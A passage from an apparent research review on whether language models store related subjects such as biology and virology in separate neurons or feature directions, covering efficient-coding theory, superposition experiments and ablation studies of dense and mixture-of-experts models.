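The same trade-off arises in the invented corpus if the units are ReLUs. The network could use the code from the nested corpus, with one unit for virology and one for "biology but not virology". It would wrongly reconstruct biology on the 50 exceptional pages, for an average squared error of 0.00005 over the corpus, but it would reduce activity on the 950 shared pages, which lowers average activity by 0.00095. Ignoring any penalty on weights, getting the 50 pages wrong gives a lower total loss unless the penalty on errors is more than 19 times the penalty on activity. This threshold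 is the number of shared pages divided by the number of exceptions.

The nonlinear autoencoder experiment used a ratio of 100, at which the 50 pages would still be enough to keep the subjects in separate units. But the imagined quality filter, which left 5 exceptions and 570 shared pages, would raise the break-even ratio to 114, so at a ratio of 100 the network would do better by ignoring the exceptions. No one has measured the equivalent ratio for a language model, and it may not have a single value.

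Counting tokens instead of pages would probably change these numbers a lot. A short news item about case numbers could contain many tokens about a virus but not about cells or genes, so the missing corner is likely to be much better filled.

### Codes that are not linear

Both proofs assume that each unit is a weighted sum of the variables plus a bias. Whittington and colleagues left this assumption out of one of their theorems and issued a correction after Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error. The correction includes a counterexample with two independent variables and four units. Each unit adds or subtracts the two variables and outputs zero when the result is negative. This mixed code reconstructs the data perfectly and uses half the energy of the best linear code. So if units can be nonlinear, even full statistical independence does not guarantee separate units.

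In a simpler example from the invented corpus, three ReLU units could respond to pages with only biology, only virology, and both subjects, respectively. Exactly one unit would be active on each page that contains either subject, so the average activity per page would be the share of such pages, 0.02005. The modular code's average is 0.021, because both of its units are active on the 950 shared pages. The difference equals the share of pages with both subjects, so a combined unit saves more activity when two subjects share pages more often. All four kinds of page exist here, and the linear theorem predicts separate units.

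The code with three units also needs more weights, since reconstructing biology, for example, requires reading from two units instead of one. Whether its total penalty is lower depends on λ, and the theory does not settle this for nonlinear networks. In the experiments, ReLU networks still separated range-independent variables, so the linear prediction is a reasonable guide for networks with similar penalties.

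### Language models lack two of the constraints

The theory also depends on non-negative activities, which most current language models do not have. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity* reports that modern models typically use the smooth functions SiLU and GELU in gated layers.

 

In a gated layer, each unit's value is a smooth function of one weighted sum, multiplied by a second weighted sum that can be positive or negative. Units can therefore be negative, and *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that their values are not strictly zero even when they are small. A unit that can be negative doesn't need a bias to keep it from going below zero, so mixed units no longer incur the penalty that came from that bias.

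Some models are exceptions because they have layers of squared ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative. These layers would be a better place to test the theory than most. *BitSparse* (2026) examined two such models. In Nemotron-H, which has 8 billion parameters, about 93% of the activities in these layers were exactly zero. In a smaller model with 162 million parameters, the share of zeros rose from about half to 82% during training. A high share of zeros does not show that units separate by subject, however, and in Whittington and colleagues' simulations a penalty for sparsity did not separate the variables.

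The standard training loss also has no penalty on activity, though developers usually do penalise large weights (weight decay), which corresponds to the λ term in the theory. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models that come closer to the theory's assumptions, with ReLU units and a training penalty on the sum of the absolute activities. Even for these models, the prediction is weaker than it would be with a penalty on squared activity. Dorrell and colleagues proved that range-independent variables get separate units when the penalty raises activity to any power above 1. With the plain sum, a mixed code can incur exactly the same penalty as a modular one.

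Without non-negativity and an activity penalty, only the penalty on weights remains. That penalty is lowest when the network stores different variables along perpendicular directions, and it doesn't change if the whole code is rotated so that each direction is spread over many units. The theory then predicts that subjects may be stored along separate directions, but not whether they get separate units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) makes this distinction for networks in general. It reports that most models built on the transformer, the design behind current language models, have units that respond to mixtures of features. Such models could still be modular if their modules don't line up with individual units, and the paper looks for a rotation that would reveal those modules.

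### Inputs that already overlap

The 2024 theorem assumes that the network receives its variables unmixed, or along perpendicular directions. But a layer inside a language model receives the output of earlier layers, which may well represent biology and virology along similar directions.

*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extended the theorem to inputs that overlap. If two variables arrive along similar directions, the penalty on weights favours units that also encode them in similar ways. This can mix variables that would otherwise separate. It can also separate variables that would otherwise mix, because the effect of the weights and the effect of a missing corner can cancel out. The new condition is still necessary and sufficient, but it now depends on how much the inputs overlap and, through this, on λ.

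For nested subjects, the two effects may oppose each other. Nesting favours a unit that subtracts virology from biology, while similar input directions favour units that add them. The optimal code could therefore still be modular, but we would need to know the overlap and λ to tell.

The extension still assumes a linear code. Its general method needs more units than samples, although the result holds for smaller networks if the best code uses few units. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington also derive a version that allows imperfect reconstruction, which is closer to how language models learn.

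### Subjects that are not single variables

A model that predicts text must distinguish photosynthesis from cell division and influenza from herpes, as well as detect whether a page contains biology. Each subject is therefore a large set of variables.

Dorrell and colleagues extended part of their result to variables with several dimensions. If two such variables are range independent, the lowest-energy code gives them separate units. This condition is much harder to meet than with one-dimensional variables, because every extreme value of one variable must occur with every extreme value of the other. Suppose biology consists of 1,000 topics and virology of 100, and that a page covers at most one topic from each. That makes 100,000 possible pairs of topics, but only 950 pages in the invented corpus contain both subjects, so more than 99% of the pairs never occur.

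The theory makes no prediction in that case. Range independence is sufficient for separate units when variables have several dimensions, but no one has shown that it is necessary. Some of the missing combinations may be harmless, since the earlier table showed that two topics that never share a page can share a unit without raising the activity cost. Other gaps could matter more, such as a virology topic that appears only alongside one biology topic.

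Units may also specialise for reasons outside this theory. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) trained networks on inputs that each came from one of several clusters, and found that many units specialised in a single cluster. A substantial fraction of these got most of their activation energy (average squared activity, summed over the clusters) from their own cluster. In two of the experiments, keeping only such units and refitting the output weights recovered most of the full network's performance. Because each input belonged to exactly one cluster, the result is more relevant to subjects that rarely appear together, such as virology and computer security, than to subjects that share pages, such as biology and virology.

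## How does co-occurrence shape the way a network arranges what it stores?

A network can keep two subjects perfectly separate without giving either one its own units, by representing each as a pattern across many units. Researchers who look inside language models usually search for such patterns, which they call feature directions. Several experiments have tested how co-occurrence in the training data affects the angles between these directions.

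### Directions and units

At each token, a hidden layer with m units produces m numbers, which we can picture as a point in m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the text, such as being about viruses. Its direction is a list of m numbers, one per unit, that the layer adds to its activity when the feature is present. A later layer can detect the feature by multiplying each unit's activity by the matching number in the list and summing the results, which gives a dot product. If two directions have a dot product of zero, they are perpendicular, and the presence of one feature does not change the sum used to detect the other.

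Suppose a layer has two units and stores two features, biology and virology. It could give biology the direction (1, 0) and virology the direction (0, 1), so that each has its own unit. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) for biology and (−0.71, 0.71) for virology, so both units respond to both subjects. The units' values are then 0.71 and 0.71 on a page about biology alone, and 0 and 1.41 on a page about both subjects. The rotation loses no information, because the dot product with biology's direction is still 1 on both pages, and the dot product with virology's direction is still 0 on the first page and 1 on the second.

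Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this rotation to explain why mixed units are not evidence that features overlap. The mixing comes from the choice of axes, while the angle between the feature directions stays at 90 degrees. Switching off a single unit would still impair the network on both subjects. With the first unit off, the biology page gives the values 0 and 0.71, which correspond to half biology and half virology.

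Superposition means storing more features in a layer than it has dimensions. A space with m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so some features' directions must overlap. Detecting one feature then also picks up part of another, which researchers call interference. Language models cannot avoid this. Llama 3 8B, for example, chooses among more than 128,000 possible tokens using a layer with 4,096 dimensions (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*).

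With a plain dot product, even one active feature produces false readings for the features that overlap with it. A nonlinear step such as a ReLU can remove some of these errors. How much harm remains depends partly on which features co-occur. In the simplest example from Shi and colleagues, two features share a single dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. A later layer can read positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second, without error unless both are present and cancel out.

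In the invented corpus of a million pages, biology and virology would cancel out on the 950 pages that contain both, so the network would miss virology on 95% of the pages that have it. If the two subjects occurred independently, they would share only 20 pages, and a network with the same arrangement would miss virology on 2% of its pages.

### Features that always or never appear together

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. In the experiments on correlation, four features, grouped in two pairs, shared two dimensions, so the researchers could draw each feature's direction as a point in a plane.

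In *Toy Models of Superposition*, training placed two features at right angles when they were always present or absent together, and in opposite directions when they were never present together. Opposite directions cancel only when both features are present, so features that never occur together can use them safely. Features that always occur together need perpendicular directions to avoid interfering with each other.

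Unlike these features, subjects on the web don't come in isolated pairs. "Virus", "cell", "protein" and "infection" appear together in many combinations, and each also appears with words from other subjects. If subjects in a language model were arranged like these features, virology and biology would be perpendicular, and virology and computer security might be opposite, which would suit a developer who wanted to remove virology alone.

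### Squeezing 10,000 words into a small layer

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the artificial features with words from real text, so that the correlations would be realistic but the features would still be known exactly. From WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they kept the 10,000 most frequent words after excluding common ones such as prepositions. Each sample is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, ignoring word order and repetition. This gave 1,621,198 samples for training and 180,133 for testing.

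The network compresses each list into m numbers and reconstructs it from them. Training minimises

loss = ‖f − ReLU(WᵀWf + b)‖²

where f is the list of ones and zeros, W holds one direction of m numbers for each word, and b holds one constant (the bias) per word. The ReLU turns negative results into zero. The same directions serve for compressing and for reconstructing, so the output for word i is

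output = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖²·fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ)·fⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the word's own contribution, which depends on the squared length of its direction. The sum is the interference from every other word in the sample, each weighted by how much its direction overlaps with the first word's.

Interference is harmful when words appear rarely and roughly independently, because it then carries no information about whether word i is present and the network has to filter it out. A negative bias does this by pushing small positive values below zero, where the ReLU removes them. But the bias also lowers the output for words that are present, so each direction needs a length close to 1 to keep the signal strong.

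Interference can help when words co-occur. Suppose two words always appear together and the layer has one dimension. If the network gives each word the direction 0.71, a sample with both produces the value 1.41, and the output for each word is 0.71 × 1.41, or about 1. Half of that comes from the word itself and half from the other. The arrangement fails only if one word appears without the other, in which case the network outputs 0.5 for both.

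Prieto and colleagues show that this works for larger groups too. If all the variation in the data fits into m dimensions, a network without the ReLU can reconstruct every word perfectly. The interference on word i (after subtracting averages) then equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)·fᵢ, so the other words supply exactly the part that the word's own direction leaves out. Real text fits into a few dimensions only approximately, so some error remains, and the ReLU and the bias can remove part of it.

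### Why small layers and weight decay favour neighbours

The two strategies need different amounts of weight. In the two-word example, the squared weights add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If each word had its own dimension and a direction of length 1, they would add up to 2.

In general, filtering requires each of the d features the network represents to have a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to about d. The helpful arrangement keeps only the m dimensions along which the data vary most, and its squared weights add up to m. With 10,000 words and a layer of 200 dimensions, the sum would be 200 for the helpful arrangement and about 10,000 for filtering, if filtering could represent every word at all. Weight decay penalises this sum, so it pushes training towards the helpful arrangement. A small layer does too, because it has too few dimensions to keep features apart.

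Prieto and colleagues showed the effect of layer size in a test with 12 artificial features, arranged in a cycle like the months of the year, with neighbours often appearing together. With fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the 12 feature directions in a circle that matched the cycle. From six to ten dimensions, it mostly formed pairs of opposite directions instead, using the ReLU to filter out interference. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own perpendicular direction, and the weights no longer reflected the correlations in the data.

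These experiments partly explain why the four-feature networks of Elhage and colleagues gave the opposite result for correlated features. Long lists of words have more shared structure than the four-feature data, where variation was spread across all the dimensions, according to Prieto and colleagues. On that data, a network that kept only the two dimensions with the most variation would have placed the members of each pair at the same point and been unable to tell them apart.

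### Word clusters at 200 and 800 dimensions

In a 200-dimensional layer, the directions of the Wikipedia words formed clear clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but became clear again when the researchers added weight decay. They found similar clusters in a small transformer and in text from OpenWebText, the corpus of pages shared on Reddit.

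One of the clusters at 200 dimensions contained scientific words, with smaller groups inside it for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. Of these results, this is the closest to the subjects this report covers, though it has no separate group for virology. The researchers saw the groups on a two-dimensional map of the directions, made with UMAP, which can distort distances. Two other mapping methods gave similar clusters of words overall, but the map of the science cluster is a single example.

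The network could only partly reconstruct many of the words in the science cluster. Prieto and colleagues found that even words with poor reconstruction scores (below 0.3, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average) still formed clusters by meaning. A network can therefore place a word near others with related meanings without being able to recover whether that word was in the text.

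The network relied heavily on surrounding words to reconstruct "Beatles". The word's reconstruction score was above 0.5 on the test samples but close to zero when the network received the word alone. Surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the samples that contained "Beatles". The bias and the ReLU kept the network from outputting "Beatles" every time a related word appeared. "Christmas" did slightly better alone, with an output of 0.2 out of 1, and depended on words such as "December" for the rest.

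For a subject like virology, this suggests that a network short of space might recognise virus-related words well on pages full of biology but badly on the rare pages without it. This weakness would be hard to notice in average scores, because nearly all the virology text would have biology around it.

Sample length also matters. When each sample covered more text, fewer dimensions captured 95% of the variation, and a decoder without the ReLU could reproduce more of the network's output. A network that had to store whole pages would therefore represent subjects that share a page but not a sentence as more closely related than one that stored single sentences.

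The transformer experiment is closer to a real language model, because the network processed words in order. But the network had to report which words had appeared so far, whereas a language model has to predict the next one. Prieto and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no complete theory of when filtering dominates and when helpful interference does.

### Do separate training runs reach the same arrangement?

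If the data determined the arrangement, networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights should have similar angles between their features. Stevinson and colleagues measured these angles while studying why small changes to an input can fool a classifier. Their networks received evidence for several classes, compressed it into a smaller layer, and had to identify the class with the most evidence.

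The researchers used three kinds of data. In the first, inputs were active independently of each other. In the second, inputs came in pairs that were active together. In the third, the classes formed a circle in which neighbours were often active together, so the correlations linked all of them. For each kind, they trained ten networks and compared all 45 pairs of networks. To compare two networks, they computed the cosine of the angle between every two class directions in each network, then correlated the two lists of cosines. A correlation of 1 means the two networks have the same pattern of angles.

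| Correlation in the inputs | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| In pairs | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Across all classes | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Correlations across all classes made the geometry nearly the same in every run, even in the largest setting. Correlating classes only in pairs had much less effect, probably because it constrains few of the angles. With six classes, three of the 15 possible pairs are correlated, but with 30 classes only 15 of 435 are. Subjects in web text are more like the classes that were all correlated, since each subject is related to many others. These correlations might therefore largely fix the angles between the subjects' directions, even if training starts from different weights.

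This measure is unaffected by rotation. Two networks can score a perfect 1 while storing the same class in different units, so the result does not show which units a subject uses or whether they are the same from run to run.

Stevinson and colleagues found that paired inputs ended up at right angles, as in the four-feature experiment, and they attribute this to networks avoiding interference. Prieto and colleagues, many of whom also worked on the Stevinson paper, found that words that appear together end up close to each other. Shi and colleagues conclude that correlation alone doesn't determine the arrangement, which also depends on the rest of the data and on the training objective. A network trained to name the class with the most evidence is rewarded for telling co-active classes apart, whereas one trained to reconstruct a long list of words from a few numbers is rewarded for letting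 one word stand in for another. Predicting the next token involves some of both.

Classes can also be stored close together without co-occurring. In image classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained from scratch, the angles between classes were again similar in every run, with "cat" close to "dog", although each image has only one label. The researchers think this reflects which classes the network confuses. When they repeated the experiment with a model pretrained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100%, and the classes became evenly spaced in an order that changed from run to run. If something similar happens with text, a model that confuses two subjects less would be less likely to store them close together.

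### Regions in a language model

Researchers don't know in advance which features a language model has, so they must estimate them. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens. It reconstructs a layer's activity by adding up the directions of the active features. Its training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active features.

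Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied about 16,000 such features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. On average, 41 were active at each token. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large text collection, through the model and split up to 1,024 tokens of each document into blocks of 256. They counted two features as co-occurring if both were active somewhere in the same block.

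Li and colleagues then grouped features that tended to be active together, without using the features' directions. They compared five measures of co-occurrence. The table shows the value of each measure for biology and virology in the invented corpus, and the value it would have if the two subjects were just as common but independent.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented corpus | Independent subjects |
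|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | Share of pages with both or neither | 0.981 | 0.979 |
| Jaccard | Pages with both ÷ pages with at least one | 0.047 | 0.001 |
| Dice | Twice the pages with both ÷ sum of the two totals | 0.090 | 0.002 |
| Overlap | Pages with both ÷ pages with the rarer subject | 0.950 | 0.020 |
| Phi | Correlation of the two yes/no labels | 0.21 | 0 |

Of the five measures, phi produced the groups that best matched the geometry, even though its maximum possible value is low for pairs that differ greatly in frequency. Simple matching can hardly distinguish strong dependence from none when both subjects are rare, because most pages contain neither. The overlap coefficient gives its highest value when a narrow subject falls entirely within a broad one.

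When the researchers divided the features into two groups, one group was active mostly on code and mathematics, and the other mostly on ordinary English. With three groups, the English features split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another mainly for scientific papers. Features in the same group also tended to have similar directions. The region for code and mathematics appeared under all five measures.

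Li and colleagues tested this against chance in two ways. First, they grouped the features again using only the angles between their directions. The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations higher than with randomly shuffled labels. Second, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's co-occurrence group from its direction. It beat the same classifier trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

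These figures rule out chance but do not measure how strong the relationship is. With 16,000 features, even a weak tendency for co-occurring features to lie close together would be many standard deviations from random. The comparison with random directions is also a weak test, since any arrangement by subject would pass it. The result shows that co-occurrence and direction are related at a coarse scale, though many co-occurring features may still be far apart.

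Features that are active together may lie close together for several reasons. They usually have related meanings, and, as the image classifiers show, a network may store similar things close together for reasons other than co-occurrence. The sparse autoencoder may also split one feature of the model into several similar ones, which would lie close together and might well appear in the same documents. Li and colleagues don't explain the structure, but they found that features with similar directions co-occurred more strongly in layer 12 than in layer 0, so the relationship probably doesn't come only from how the model represents individual words.

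The groups are also much broader than individual subjects. Text on virology, general biology and chemistry would presumably all activate the group for scientific papers. Testing whether virology has its own neighbourhood within that group would require a finer division, with labels for each subject.

### What to expect for virology and biology

None of these experiments measured the angle between biology and virology in a language model. The most direct calculation possible uses the invented corpus. If a network without a ReLU had to store both subjects in one dimension, the best direction would depend only on how much each subject varies and how strongly they vary together. Biology would have a length of 0.999 and virology a length of 0.050, pointing the same way. The network would then output about 0.05 for virology on every biology page, close to the true share of 4.75%. Virology would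 appear right next to biology, but the network would have stored only a guess about how often virology occurs on biology pages, much like the poorly reconstructed words in the science cluster.

With two dimensions available, the same network could store both subjects perfectly, along perpendicular directions. A language model is somewhere between these cases because it has far more dimensions but also far more to store. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the number of useful features grows with the size of the model, so features would still have to share dimensions in larger models.

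The 50 virology pages without biology have little effect on this geometry. Adding biology to all of them would change the length of virology's direction only from 0.050 to 0.052. Those pages determined whether the theory of range independence predicted separate units, but the geometry in the word experiments depends on averages over the whole corpus.

The most likely arrangement is therefore that virology and biology have neighbouring or partly overlapping directions, with more overlap in smaller models and under stronger weight decay. This overlap does not determine whether either subject has a dedicated unit. Suppose biology's direction is (1, 0) and virology's is (0.6, 0.8). The second unit responds only to virology. Switching it off lowers the virology reading on a virology page from 1 to 0.36 and leaves the biology reading unchanged. Subtracting virology's whole direction from the layer's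 activity would remove all of virology but also lower the biology reading on a biology page from 1 to 0.64.

The subjects rotated by 45 degrees behave in the opposite way. Subtracting virology's direction leaves biology intact, because the two directions are perpendicular, but switching off either unit damages both subjects. The angle between two directions is therefore not enough to predict the effect of switching off units in a trained model.

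## Do trained language models have separate neurons for separate subjects?

To look for dedicated units, researchers record how strongly each unit responds to text on different subjects, then switch off the units that favour one subject (ablation) and see which abilities the model loses. Several teams have tested ordinary language models this way, where nobody assigned units to subjects beforehand, and their main results conflict.

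### Academic subjects in 939,008 units

The clearest negative result comes from an unreviewed preprint, *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026). It examined all 939,008 units in the feed-forward layers of three models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. These layers process each token separately between the attention steps.

They sorted exam questions into four groups: quantitative subjects such as mathematics and physics, biomedical subjects, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. For each unit, they averaged its absolute activity over the questions in each group, then divided each average by the sum of all four to get that group's share. A unit with no preference has a share of 25% for every group. They looked for units with a share above 60% for one group. Such a unit is more than 4.5 times as active on that group as on the other three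 on average.

No unit passed the test. In every model, 99% of units had a highest share of 38.8% or less, so they were less than twice as active on their top group as on the rest.

But averaging over whole questions can hide a specialised unit. Suppose a unit has an activity of 1 on ordinary tokens and 10 on tokens about viruses, which make up 5% of the biomedical text and none of the rest. Its average is 1.45 on biomedical questions and 1 on the others, for a share of 33%. The share would reach 60% only if tokens about viruses made up 39% of the biomedical text. The biomedical group also combines biology, chemistry, anatomy and clinical knowledge, so averaging would dilute the response of a chemistry-only unit in the same way.

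Averages also discard information about which units act together. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, tried to predict a model's perplexity on a passage from its internal activity. In three small models, the correlations between pairs of units explained 85% to 91% of the variation, while the units' activity levels explained 39% to 43%. They predicted perplexity rather than subject, but the gap shows how much a unit-by-unit average can miss.

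The ablation results were less clear-cut than the count. For each group, Armstrong and colleagues set the 2% of units with the highest shares to zero and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing the same number of random units. Accuracy on the matching group fell by 0.121 to 0.181 more than under random removal, depending on the model, and accuracy on the other groups fell by 0.031 to 0.076 more. If these are fractions of 1, as seems likely, the extra drops were 12 to 18 percentage points on the matching group and 3 to 8 on the others.

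Damage to the matching group was therefore up to 2.4 times as large as damage elsewhere. This shows some selectivity, although Armstrong and colleagues describe the pattern as flat. They also write that damage at the subject level did not differ from random removal, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 12 points or more. Removing the elementary science units hurt every group, which accounts for some of the spillover. Elementary science questions rely on general vocabulary and common sense, which the other groups need too.

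### Reading the subject without needing a unit

Armstrong and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the models' activity, and it identified a question's group more than 85% of the time. This is compatible with finding no selective units, because a probe can combine weak signals from many units. Suppose 1,000 units each differ between two subjects by a tenth of a standard deviation, independently of one another. A single unit would identify the subject 52% of the time, while a probe that combined all 1,000 would be right about 94% of the time.

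The probe may also have detected where the questions came from. All the elementary science questions came from two benchmarks that the other groups did not use, and each benchmark has its own style.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information, or that it would perform worse without particular units. High activity does not prove that a unit is necessary either. Armstrong and colleagues cite earlier work in which switching off units that strongly favoured one language had almost no language-specific effect.

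### Languages and code

The same three models gave a very different result when Armstrong and colleagues compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. They used passages of 512 tokens and measured damage by the rise in loss. The loss figures in the table are averages over the four kinds of text and exclude the damage from removing the same number of random units.

| Model | Units with a share above 60% | Rise in loss on the matching text | Rise in loss on the other three |
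|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.14% | 1.82 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.65% | 2.19 | −0.06 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.84% | 3.37 | 0.01 |

A rise of 1.82 in loss multiplies perplexity by about six, and a rise of 3.37 by about 29. Disabling the units for one kind of text did no more damage to the other kinds than disabling random units did. Armstrong and colleagues report ratios of damage to matching text over damage to other text as high as 595 to 1, but these ratios mean little when the damage to other text is almost zero.

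The largest effect was on Chinese in the Mistral model, where removing 2% of the units raised the loss by 8.58 on Chinese and by 0.013 on English. This result accounts for much of the apparent growth in the effect with model size. Without Chinese, the average rise in the Mistral model would be about 1.6, lower than the four-way average for the smallest model. The three models also come from different developers, so size is not the only difference between them.

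Even these units were not fully dedicated to code or to a language. Removing the code units lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in English, by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random units. With no units removed, the models solved only 31% to 41% of the 150 problems. The code units looked exclusive because mathematics was not one of the four kinds of text in the comparison. Any claim that a unit is dedicated therefore depends on which other kinds of text the researchers tested.

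Most of the Spanish and Chinese units were in the last few layers, where a model turns its internal state into a choice of the next token. They may have more to do with writing Spanish words or Chinese characters than with knowledge learned from Spanish or Chinese text. If so, they are a poor guide to what a virology unit would do.

### Does separable text explain the difference?

Armstrong and colleagues propose that separate units form only where the training text can be separated token by token. Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, so training on Chinese repeatedly adjusts one set of weights and leaves the weights used for English largely unchanged. Questions about cell respiration and differential equations are both in English and share similar grammar and some academic vocabulary, so training on either subject adjusts many of the same weights.

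The idea is plausible, and it fits the experiment described earlier in which units specialised when every input belonged to exactly one cluster. But Armstrong and colleagues did not measure any model's training text, and in one case they infer its contents from the result. Removing the Chinese units lowered the Llama model's score on the mathematics problems by 10 points but did not lower the Mistral model's, and they attribute this to how much Chinese mathematics was presumably in each model's training text.

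The sizes of the effects for languages and subjects are also not comparable, because the language tests measured loss on long passages and the subject tests measured accuracy on short questions. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only four broad subjects and three fairly small models, and that other ways of choosing units might find ones they missed. The preprint also gives two different figures, 72% and about 94%, for the share of the maximum damage that the top 2% of units cause. Its details need replication before anyone relies on them.

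### Units that change the answer

Another approach is to look for units that affect the answer, however active they are. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this for six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks cover four kinds of ability rather than academic subjects: language (mostly English grammar), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. These abilities involve different networks in the human brain.

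Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but need different answers. "The keys on the table" calls for "are", for example, and "The key on the table" calls for "is". Han and colleagues ran both prompts through the model and scored each unit as

score = (value on the original prompt − value on the alternative) × sensitivity of the answer to the unit

The sensitivity is a gradient, the same kind of quantity that training uses to adjust weights. A unit whose activity drops from 2.0 to 1.5, with a sensitivity of 0.4, scores 0.2. A unit whose activity drops from 5 to 1 without affecting the answer scores zero, although it changed far more.

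For each task, they took the 0.1% of units with the highest scores, about 1,300 to 2,500 units depending on the model. They measured the overlap between the sets for different tasks with the Jaccard coefficient. For the ablation, they set the top units from one task to the values those units would have had on another task's alternative prompt, and recorded how much accuracy fell on that other task.

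| Kind of task | Overlap with the same kind | Overlap with other kinds | Accuracy lost on the same kind | Accuracy lost on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

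The pattern held in all six models, although the ablation difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05%, so tasks of different kinds share far more units than expected by chance. Tasks of the same kind overlap by an average of 12.9%. This means that two such tasks have only about 23% of their units in common, so most of each set is specific to its task.

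The size of the damage depends on the method. Giving a unit its value from the alternative prompt does more than remove the unit, because it pushes the model towards a wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead set the units to zero in one 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points on the same kind of task, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 on other kinds. The units were still selective, but the model could do most of the tasks without them.

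Tasks of the same kind also have similar prompts, which could make their units overlap. As a control, Han and colleagues applied the same analysis to GPT-2, a small, old model that could do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. The three kinds of reasoning did not separate in GPT-2, so the result does not come only from the wording. In a second control, grouping the tasks by prompt similarity recovered the four kinds much less well than grouping them by shared units. But the scores come from the last token before the answer, and every arithmetic answer is a number, so some of the overlap may reflect the form of the answer.

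Han and colleagues' explanation is nearly the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues'. Han's team argues that predicting the next word of a detective novel can take grammar, logic, physics and an understanding of motives all at once, and that separate units keep these computations from interfering with each other. On that view, abilities that a model must use on the same text come under pressure to separate. If Armstrong and colleagues' rule applied to subjects, subjects that share text would share units. Neither team tested its explanation directly, but Han and colleagues do show that separation can arise in models trained without the activity penalty that the theory of range independence relies on.

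### Medicine, mathematics and code in mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many separate blocks of units, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for specialised units in six such models. Their texts cover everyday chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Four of these five categories come in two formats, multiple-choice questions and longer texts, which makes nine groups. No group is specifically about biology, chemistry or computer security.

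Zhou and colleagues scored each unit by its activity, weighted by how strongly the router used its expert and by the size of the unit's outgoing weights. In each layer, they selected the highest-scoring units for each group and measured what fraction of one group's units also appeared in another's. To see how stable these sets were, they also split each group's 128 documents in half and compared the sets from the two halves.

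With the top 6.25% of units selected, two halves of the same group shared 58% to 74% of their units, depending on the model. Different groups shared 15% to 24%, and chance would give about 6%. Overlap was higher within a group than between groups in all 24 combinations of six models and four cut-offs. At the 6.25% cut-off, 28% to 40% of the units selected for a group were selected for no other group.

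The average is weaker evidence that subjects have their own units than it looks, because 21 of the 36 pairs of groups it covers include Chinese or code, for which Armstrong and colleagues also found separate units. Only four of the pairs compare medicine with mathematics, and the multiple-choice mathematics group includes some science questions, so the average gives little evidence about closely related sciences.

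The format of the text mattered almost as much as its subject. Averaged over the four cut-offs, the sets of units for multiple-choice questions and for longer texts on the same subject shared 35% of their units, while two samples with the same subject and format shared 61% to 67%. Different subjects in the same format shared less, between 14% and 25% at the 6.25% cut-off. A researcher who compared medical exam questions with web pages on mathematics would therefore find some differences caused by format rather than subject.

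To test whether the separation follows the tokens, Zhou and colleagues recomputed the overlaps using only tokens that occurred in every group. There were only 6 to 11 such tokens, making up 9% to 16% of the text. Overlap between different groups rose, in one model from 24% to 48%, but the gap between same-group and different-group overlap kept 74% to 91% of its original size. The same tokens activate partly different units in different contexts, so vocabulary alone does not explain the separation.

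They then removed the top 10% of units for each group to test whether performance depended on them. Removing the code units reduced scores on two programming benchmarks to 0.4% or less in all six models, and removing either set of mathematics units reduced GSM8K scores to 1.1% or less. Removing a random 10% never lowered a score by more than 16 points on any task. The results for medicine were less clear. Scores on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, fell by 5 to 38 points in five models but rose in the sixth because its default answer changed.

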